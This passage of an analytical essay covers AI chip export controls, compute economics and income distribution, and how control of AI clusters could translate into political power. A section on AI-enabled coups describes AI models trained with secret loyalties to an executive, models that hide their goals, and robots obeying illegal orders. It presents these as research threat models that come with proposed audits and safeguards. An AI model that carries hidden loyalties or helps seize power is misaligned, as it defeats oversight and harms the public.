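The controls on equipment and memory work against the first of these. Chip controls give SMIC and Huawei a protected market, but they can't serve its customers if SMIC can't buy EUV machines or Huawei can't get enough memory. Chip controls and equipment controls therefore have opposing effects on Chinese chipmakers, and it makes little sense to judge them as a single policy. Banning chips but selling the tools to make them would help Huawei. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the controls before the Senate in June 2026, he called those on manufacturing equipment crucial.

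The second premise has looked doubtful since 2026, when the United States offered H200s and the Chinese government restricted imports. China had also been subsidizing chipmakers through a national fund since 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Supporters of Huang's view can reply that Beijing had by then learned from the controls not to trust American supply. When the H20 ban ended in July 2025, the founder of a Chinese chip website told AFP that companies would stay focused on domestic chips because nobody could tell how long sales would be allowed. Both explanations are plausible, and if the second is true, resuming sales would not restore the dependence Huang wants to preserve.

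DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. This fits the substitution argument, but other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training. Companies can switch to Chinese chips more easily for running finished models than for training them. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, says Ascend and Cambricon processors can already handle many such tasks.

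#### The Chinese government's position

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November 2026 that it firmly opposed the limits on remote access. In its view, they interfere with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupt the global chip supply chain. It promised unspecified countermeasures, for which China's restrictions on rare earths are the obvious candidate.

China objects to American limits on chip sales while also limiting imports of the same chips. In December 2025, Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to show that they were also buying domestic processors. These positions are consistent if Beijing wants to decide how fast Chinese companies move away from Nvidia. American controls take that choice away for the most advanced chips, where Chinese substitutes are weakest.

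#### What would settle the argument

DeepSeek's V5 would be better evidence of whether the controls are working than rising output at Huawei, which both sides expect. If V5 really is trained on Huawei chips and comes out a few months behind the best American models, the replacement of Nvidia chips is going well, although distillation could also have helped DeepSeek. A long delay, or a quiet return to Nvidia, would suggest that the controls still constrain Chinese developers.

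The deadline of 17 February 2027 offers another test. If data centers comply and Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, Chinese developers had been relying heavily on rented chips. If the models don't fall further behind, either smuggled chips or Chinese ones have replaced the rented ones. The price of smuggled Nvidia hardware would help show which, since buyers should pay a shrinking premium for it if Huawei's chips are becoming good substitutes.

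The clearest sign of successful substitution would be Huawei winning large orders in countries where customers can also buy Nvidia's latest chips. Sales in China can't show this, because Chinese buyers don't have a free choice.

### What the controls cost other countries

Some data center operators in Southeast Asia came to depend on Chinese demand, which the United States had long tolerated. They now need licenses or new tenants. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce the company's total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. A company that has built a data center in Johor for a Chinese tenant is more exposed because, unlike Nvidia's racks, the building can't be sent elsewhere.

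The added licenses also favor American owners. Microsoft can bring AI chips into Malaysia without a country license if its supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian company has to apply and wait. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). A government that wants local ownership therefore has a reason to police exports for the United States, while one that doesn't mind foreign ownership can let American hyperscalers build instead. Both choices give the United States more influence over a country that the controls were never aimed at.

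Under the new rule, a factory needs a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer has approved or authorized status. Holland & Knight warns that companies headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized. Those that don't already have approved status face immediate disruption. BIS wants to stop Chinese designers from using front companies to get chips made at foreign factories, but the paperwork can also delay an Israeli startup with no Chinese customers for months.

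Policy changes also make planning harder for data center owners. Within two years, an owner in Singapore or Brazil had to prepare for the Diffusion Rule's tiers, then for their cancellation, and then for a new license with different terms. A large data center takes more than a year to build, so an owner could order chips under one policy and receive them under another.

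## How computing capacity becomes work and income

Withholding chips from a rival makes sense only because chips can do valuable work. A company's earnings from a cluster depend on how many people's work the cluster can do and how much of the revenue goes to chipmakers.

### Counting digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could support. One digital worker is the AI output that matches a person's working day on tasks AI can already do. Epoch AI measured this output in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, which are usually a little shorter than a word.

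The calculation starts with the number of tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, could produce in a day.

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference.
2. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision common in inference. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. At 12%, the 480,000 chips do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
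3. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes two operations. A token therefore costs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP.
4. Dividing 10²⁵ by these costs gives between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and developers who connect their own programs to the model might add another 4 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

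Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder, because nobody knows how many tokens a day of human work is worth. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. But a model may need far more tokens than a person to finish the same job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks timed with skilled people, found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, an eight-hour day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 was doing the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

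Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The low end is about a fifth of the 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer, and the high end is more than the whole workforce of the United States.

Earlier estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's inference chips could replace just over 100,000 people, about one-sixtieth of Epoch AI's median estimate. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo cites brain estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would cut the number to between 100 and 12,000. The token method seems better because it starts from work that models have done.

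#### Rescaling to the end of 2025

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research. With 870,000 H100e on inference, the estimate becomes

7 million × (870,000 ÷ 480,000) ≈ 13 million digital workers.

The interval grows in proportion, to between about 730,000 and 540 million.

This calculation assumes that each token still takes the same amount of compute, that chips run at the same share of their theoretical speed, that a day's work still takes the same number of tokens, and that customers want the extra output. Half of the original estimate came from messages people had sent, and buying more chips doesn't bring in more messages, so the 13 million is closer to a measure of capacity than of work done. But demand has grown quickly. Google's chief executive said in October 2026 that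 its models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

If the five largest frontier developers each used half their compute for inference, they had about 45 million digital workers between them at the end of 2025. That is just over 1% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Even if AI could do every job, there would not have been enough chips to replace most people. A company could still have a large effect on one field, such as AI research, by concentrating its chips there. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers together employ only about 10,000 people, including staff who do no research.

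AI is usually much cheaper than people for the tasks it can do. An hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does.

Who keeps the savings from using AI depends on competition among AI companies and the supply of chips. Suppose an engineer charges $75 for a job that an AI can do at a running cost of $5. If several AI companies compete, customers pay close to $5 and keep most of the $70 saving. If only one company can supply the AI, it can charge almost $75. If many companies offer the AI but chips are scarce, they bid against each other for chips, and most of the $70 goes to whoever owns or makes the hardware.

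### When compute sets the wage

Restrepo's model describes an economy where AI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute. The amount of any task that gets done is

human labor + (compute used ÷ α),

where α is the compute needed to match one worker. A task that takes a lot of compute has a high α, and a task that no computer can do has an infinite one.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck. Supplementary work, such as live performance, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows.

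The model makes four main assumptions:

- α eventually becomes finite for every task, including physical and social ones.
- The stock of compute keeps growing without limit.
- Doubling both compute and labor doubles output.
- Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute receive what they add to output.

Under these assumptions, compute eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

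Y = A × (Q + H).

Here Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker earns A × α, where α is the compute needed for the most compute-intensive task that worker can do. An employer who can get a day's work from compute for $200 won't pay a person $201. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise employers would automate their jobs too.

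Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do one worker's daily work, and each unit adds $20 of output. The wage is then $200 a day. In an economy with 100 such workers, H, the compute needed to match all of their work, is 1,000 units.

| Compute (units a day) | Output a day | Wage | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40,000 | $200 | $20,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $200,000 | $200 | $20,000 | 10% |
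| 99,000 | $2,000,000 | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |

The economy grows fifty-fold while the wage stays the same, so workers share in the growth only if they own compute or someone gives them part of the income from it.

More efficient software doesn't necessarily lower the wage. If every task needs half as much compute, each unit produces twice as much and its price rises from $20 to $40. Work that took 10 units now takes 5, which still cost $200. But if only one occupation becomes easier to automate, compute still sells for about $20 a unit, and people in that occupation can earn only about $100.

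Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI, because they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If an efficient economy doesn't set up such a zone, workers must be adding at least as much to output where they are. The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since the zone would have to outbid AI companies for those resources. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

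The price of AI in 2025 reflects demand for systems that can do only some tasks, so it is a poor guide to where AI would cap wages if it could do everything. If an hour of programming costs $10 at most, that price would put the cap far below what programmers earn. But if AI could do everything, employers would want to replace billions of people when there was only enough compute to replace tens of millions, and the price of compute would rise steeply. The shortage of chips would hold wages up for a while and make the owners of chips rich.

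How long this protection would last depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Epoch AI's median estimate is that one H100e does the work of about 15 people, so the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 could have matched 290 million people. If compute grew 2.3-fold a year, it would match the whole human workforce in about three years. If replacing one person instead takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100e, matching the workforce would take about 15 years at the same growth rate. These calculations cover only the supply of compute, and AI might not be able to do all the jobs by then.

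Restrepo describes two ways the change could happen. If chips are the limit, companies automate each task only when they have compute to spare, and wages adjust gradually. If software is the limit, the chips are already available when a new ability arrives, so companies automate the task at once and some people's wages drop suddenly to the compute cap.

### Capital's share of income

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expect labor's share of income to fall to zero. The essay covers all productive capital, including robots and factories as well as chips. Capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries.

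Capital hasn't taken a larger share of income because tools need people to use them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, they get cheaper and the people who can swing them become more valuable. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies suggests that capital doesn't easily replace labor in the American economy. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this pattern, because robots that can build and run other robots would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%.

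If automation is only partial, labor's share of income could rise. As AI makes most things cheap, spending shifts toward the important services that still need people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) similarly finds that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, but collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it.

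#### Work that stays human

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's (2025) official response to Restrepo's paper, in *Discussion*, gives sport as an example of work that compute can't replace, because spectators want to see people struggle. This doesn't undermine Restrepo's main result, since the economy can grow without more athletes.

Physical work is a more serious problem. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottleneck tasks to the model. If compute can't do even one of them, human labor stays essential however many chips there are. If compute can do all of them but only in very large amounts, people keep some of this work as long as the supply of compute has an upper limit. Restrepo answers this by counting the machines and energy that computers control as part of "compute." That works in the equations, but then owning AI chips is only part of owning compute, and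 robot makers and power companies would get some of the income.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking AI's work. A law firm with 10,000 digital workers and 20 partners can safely send out only what the partners have time to review. If it sends out the rest unchecked, it may appear productive while doing hidden damage. The argument fits the way many companies use AI now, but checking limits long-run growth only if AI stays worse than people at finding AI's mistakes.

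#### The price of chips

Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing and doesn't model its cost. Thompson and colleagues point out that the performance of ordinary microprocessors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer. If their improvement slows too, and algorithms stop getting more efficient, twice as much compute will cost about twice as much money, and employing people could remain cheaper for many tasks that AI can do.

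A 2024 study examined tasks that computer vision could already do and found that people would remain the cheaper choice for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Adoption may be faster with general-purpose models, which companies can rent instead of building their own.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already use computers, and many earn more because of them. Those workers could lose a lot from full automation and still be better off than they would be in an economy without compute. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

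#### Competition

In Restrepo's model, nobody can raise the price of compute by holding it back. A company that owned most of the world's chips could do so by leaving some idle. That would shrink the economy and make the company's owner richer, but it would also raise the wage cap, because replacing a worker would cost more. If the chip owners were also the main employers, or used their wealth to change labor law, they might pay workers less than the cap. Thompson and colleagues raise the worry about political power.

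With strong competition, capital's share could be close to 100% even though no company earned unusual profits. Buyers would get AI work at cost, and most of that cost would be an ordinary return on an enormous stock of chips. Part of the income would go to replacing equipment. If a chip brings in $10,000 a year but loses $7,000 of its value, its owner can spend only $3,000 without shrinking the business. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) lists how fast equipment wears out among several questions that the debate tends to mix together.

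### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Company accounts show that most of the profit from AI so far has gone to the companies that supply the hardware, though as of 2026 there is no fully automated economy to measure.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this money pays for assets other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses.

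Nvidia's revenue from large cloud companies was $60.1 billion in its quarter ending 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is at most about 29% of the four companies' spending. The rest went on things such as buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips.

| Company | Revenue in the quarter | Operating margin a year earlier | Operating margin in 2026 |
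|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 63% | 67% |
| SK Hynix | about $78 billion | 47% | 80% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 51% | 59% |

An operating margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, research and administration, but before interest and tax. The Nvidia margins follow from figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), and the TSMC margins from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). SK Hynix published its own margins (SK hynix, 2026; SK hynix, 2025). Its operating profit for the quarter was about $62 billion, more than TSMC's total revenue.

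If a cloud company pays Nvidia one dollar, Nvidia spends about 8 cents on research and administration and 25 cents on production, and keeps 67 cents as operating profit. If all 25 cents went to chip components, with two-thirds of it for memory, as Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, memory makers would receive 17 cents and, at SK Hynix's margin, keep 13. TSMC would receive the other 8 cents and keep 5. Nvidia, the memory makers and TSMC would together keep 85 cents of the dollar as operating profit. The true figure is lower, because Nvidia also pays for boards, racks and assembly, whose suppliers probably have much lower margins.

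Some of this money comes back to the customers. Nvidia held $109.7 billion of stakes in other companies in October, more than half of it in private companies. Meta plans to raise $95 billion by selling securities with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. When chip sellers finance their own customers, sales overstate how much outsiders are willing to pay for AI, and if a customer fails, the sellers lose both their investment and future sales.

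#### The cloud companies' side

Cloud companies earn money from AI developers and other customers. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% to $46 billion at Amazon's cloud business, 48% to $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure and 103% to $31 billion at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $157 billion at an annual rate.

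The owners of the AI clusters planned capital spending of about $590 billion for 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses about $118 billion of its value each year, which leaves $39 billion of the extra revenue for electricity, staff and a return to investors. If it lasts only four years, about $9 billion is left. This comparison slightly understates the return, since chips bought late in 2026 will earn most of their revenue later, and many of them run the owners' own products. But some of the extra revenue doesn't come from AI. Owning clusters doesn't yet appear to earn much more than a normal return.

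The four largest spenders put $497 billion into capital projects in nine months, almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. Of the four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined negative free cash flow of about $45 billion.

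Cloud companies have borrowed to keep spending. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also reports that Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027. For now, money is moving from the cloud companies' shareholders and lenders to the chip suppliers' shareholders.

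### Rent and normal profit

Rent is income above what a supplier needs to stay in business, earned because what it sells is scarce. A high margin doesn't prove that a company is earning rent, because investors need a normal profit to keep their money in it. Chip factories require a lot of investment, so a margin that looks generous in other industries may be necessary there. TSMC spent $13.8 billion on plant and equipment in the third quarter, about 30% of its revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

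The memory business shows rent most clearly. SK Hynix's revenue rose by 80 trillion won in a year while its costs rose by only 8 trillion, so about 90% of the extra revenue became profit. The main cause was higher prices. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that the price of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose by more than 25% in one quarter.

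SK Hynix was already expanding in 2025, so its 47% margin that year must have been enough to keep it in business. With that margin and its actual costs, it would have had revenue of about 40 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, but it took in 105 trillion. The difference of 65 trillion won (about $48 billion) is a rough estimate of the quarter's extra rent. Total rent was probably higher, since memory was already in short supply in 2025.

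It is hard to tell how much of Nvidia's profit comes from the shortage of chips and how much comes from years of research and from software that customers don't want to give up. More factories would reduce the profit from the shortage, but only a competing chip that customers liked as much would reduce the rest.

Wei's caution about raising prices suggests that TSMC could charge more. By holding prices down during a shortage, it leaves some of the rent to customers such as Nvidia, which can buy wafers below their market value and sell the finished chips at full price. Memory makers have shown less restraint on prices. Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% the next quarter, and more expensive memory is a likely reason.

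### Whether the rents last

High prices encourage suppliers to expand, and rents shrink when supply catches up with demand. SK Hynix plans to invest much more in 2027 and expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the last quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Memory makers have responded to past shortages by expanding until there was a glut, and SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023.

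SK hynix says this time is different and expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Its memory is effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), and long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports the company's claim that customers want twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it can deliver. These claims may overstate demand, because sellers benefit from talk of a shortage and customers who fear missing out often order more than they need.

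The agreements may also protect sales volumes better than prices. SK Hynix says their structure "reflects market conditions," which suggests that prices can fall if the market does. But if costs and volumes stayed the same, prices would have to fall 62% just to bring the margin back to its 2025 level.

Nvidia has taken on some of the risk. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed most of the latest increase to multi-year memory contracts. If demand for AI chips fell in 2027, Nvidia would have to pay for components it couldn't sell, while the memory makers would keep part of their income.

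A fall in demand could end the rents sooner than new factories would. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), eToro analyst Zavier Wong said chipmakers would quickly feel a slowdown by the biggest buyers. SK Hynix's finance chief has admitted that large customers are looking more closely at the returns on their projects. Investors seem unsure too. SK Hynix shares had fallen by more than half from their peak but were still up almost 130% since the end of 2025, according to cash.ch's *SK Hynix übertrifft Erwartungen*.

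TSMC is expanding with some caution. It kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion even though demand far exceeded supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), and Wei called its planning for 2027 prudent. This caution spares TSMC the cost of empty factories if demand falls, but it prolongs the shortage if demand holds up.

Memory rents will probably shrink first, because three experienced companies can all add capacity. TSMC's and Nvidia's advantages should last longer, since competitors must match their skills as well as their spending. All of them could keep earning rents for many years if demand for AI work keeps growing faster than the supply of chips. In Restrepo's model, labor's share would not recover if these rents ended. Compute receives 99% of income in the last row of the table even if every chip sells at cost.

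### Who owns the shares

Profits from chips and clusters go to shareholders, so who owns the shares matters as much as how much of total income goes to capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for ownership of public companies' shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

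If 42 of the 100 workers in Restrepo's economy own no compute, they earn $200 a day in every row of the table. If the other 58 own all the compute in equal shares, each receives an extra $345 a day in the first row and about $34,000 in the last, though real ownership is far less even.

Many people hold most of their wealth in their homes, which won't earn them much from AI. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making or running AI. Trammell and Patel also worry that small investors can't buy into the best young companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They cited xAI as a company that ordinary retirement savers couldn't invest in directly, but its parent company, SpaceX, has since gone public, in June 2026.

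Trammell and Patel think full automation might leave the income Gini at around 0.95 if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments, so the gap could keep widening unless governments redistributed some of the income.

Employees and countries can gain from chip profits too. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and to pay employees another 10 trillion won in its own shares. South Korea's central bank attributed about half of the country's economic growth in the third quarter to the semiconductor industry.

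Few countries have a chip company like SK Hynix. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines and make cheap labor more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, that advantage would disappear, and each country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Countries with plenty of energy for data centers might do better, but natural resources currently account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreign companies own many of the resources in poor countries.

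## How control of clusters could become political power

Income from chips can buy political influence, as income from oil or banking can. Some researchers worry about a more direct kind of power: a ruler who could run AI in place of soldiers, officials and workers might no longer need those people's consent. The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy going.
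2. AI could replace those people.
3. Whoever directs the most capable AI, and can run enough of it, would then need far fewer people to cooperate.
4. Control of hardware decides who that is.

History supports the first premise well, since governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. The second is a forecast. Even the estimate that OpenAI had 13 million digital workers at the end of 2025 covers only tasks that AI could already do, which don't include fighting a war. The third premise requires AI to obey the person who directs it. If AI might also refuse orders, a ruler who replaced people with it would still face the risk of refusal.

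### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They assume the AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can also control robots. Hardware matters much more to some of these methods than to others.

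One route is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening war. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. The head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots obey. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

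The leader in this example needs enough chips to run the robots but doesn't have to own the chips. Ownership matters less than who decides what the AI will obey and who has the authority to deploy it.

A chief executive could also gain power through AI models that are secretly loyal to him. He could tell the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successor. Eventually an army could buy one of these later models. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though Forethought considers the deception seen in today's models basic and easy to discover.

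Giving an AI model a hidden loyalty requires control of its training, which a company can have without owning a cluster. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on rented chips. A government that runs a company's model on its own cluster still gets any loyalties the model already has.

Hardware matters most to the third route, exclusive access, in which a few people keep the best AI for themselves. They might use it to design weapons, hack into the army's systems or plan how to dismantle a constitution by legal means. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run one billion to ten billion copies of an AI as capable as a person, if the AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Rising training costs leave fewer competitors, and a company with a temporary lead could extend it by buying more chips. A company's senior executives could also move chips from customers' work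 to their own projects.

Even here, a large cluster isn't enough without a leading model. Someone with only open-weight models would be months behind the frontier, and that gap could become very large if AI sped up AI research.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want armies to buy AI from several independent developers and no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties and disclosure of how companies use their compute. Records of chip use could reveal a large secret project but wouldn't show whether an ordinary training run had a hidden purpose. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expect some would-be plotters to act only if they see an easy opportunity.

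### States that live on resource income

A government might also stop needing its people gradually, without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future government funded by income from AI with present ones funded by oil or minerals. Most governments have a financial reason to pay for schools, roads and courts, because productive citizens pay more tax, but a government that gets its money from oil has less reason to do so. Economists and political scientists call the result the resource curse.

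Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If AI did nearly all the work and labor's share of income fell to 1%, as in the last row of the table based on Restrepo's model, a government would have to raise almost all its revenue from the owners of compute and other capital. It would then have little financial reason to educate its people.

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has avoided the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service and little corruption. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals, but where almost three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

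This comparison doesn't show much. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways. The Congo's $24 trillion is also the value of minerals still in the ground, so it doesn't show what the government would do with the money.

Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat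 of revolt.

Resource income doesn't automatically lead a government to neglect its people. Norwegians could vote their government out and Omanis could rebel, no matter how much tax they paid. AI might leave the vote intact in a country with strong institutions. But if machines that obeyed the ruler replaced police and soldiers, the threat of revolt would be much weaker. The resource curse would be most dangerous in an autocracy that had already automated its security forces.

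Another weakness in the comparison with oil is that oil keeps its value underground, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and rivals keep releasing better AI models. A government that relied on AI for revenue would have to keep reinvesting and stay on good terms with the few suppliers of new chips. Most countries also have no large clusters to tax. They could lose the income tax their workers pay without collecting much from AI companies, which is a different problem from the resource curse and perhaps a worse one.

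### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could eventually lose their influence over the economy and the state for good, even without a plot or a sudden breakthrough in AI. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry does the same because AI is faster. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but companies and governments serve people partly because they need them, and each replacement reduces that need. Kulveit and colleagues consider the permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe.

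People could lose their bargaining power even if ownership of chips weren't concentrated. If a thousand companies owned clusters of equal size, competition would push all of them to automate, so breaking up the hyperscalers wouldn't prevent this loss. The total number of chips matters more than who owns them, because people keep their bargaining power as long as there are too few chips to replace most of them.

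*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination may be hard to sustain, because chip factories depend on stable trade, skilled engineers and parts from several continents, all of which could suffer if institutions were failing. The objection would be weaker if AI ran the factories too. The scenarios are also hard to test early on, because the first steps toward disempowerment would look like ordinary automation.

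### Who wins a dispute over a cluster

The argument's fourth premise was that control of hardware determines who directs the most capable AI. But the company that owns a cluster, the company that uses it and the government with authority over it can want different things. Some recent disputes show how much each can do.

#### A tenant and its landlord

Anthropic trains Claude and decides how it behaves, but rents nearly all its chips. In May 2026, it signed a lease covering more than 220,000 AI chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The companies later added part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's filings, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. But Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, after which either company could leave with 90 days'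 notice. He promised "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026).

The companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports from Anthropic's October stock-market filing that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month. Neither side can give notice on one agreement before January 2027 or on the other before March 2027.

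The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel its compute agreement with Anthropic in a shortage, then offer Anthropic the same chips at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the cancellation clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At full delivery, the increase Palihapitiya described would cost Anthropic an extra $37 billion to $74 billion a year. Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity quickly.

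Anthropic has protected itself partly by renting computing power from several companies. It plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, of which at most $84.5 billion, about a sixth, would go to SpaceX, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). SpaceX's share is probably larger in the next few years. SpaceX also has a lot to lose, since Anthropic is its largest customer.

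If SpaceX took the chips back, it could run its own Grok models on them, but it wouldn't get Claude or the people who build it. A company that rents out chips can limit how much AI its customer runs, and it might use the threat of taking the chips back to change what the customer does with that AI. So far the public argument between SpaceX and Anthropic has been about price.

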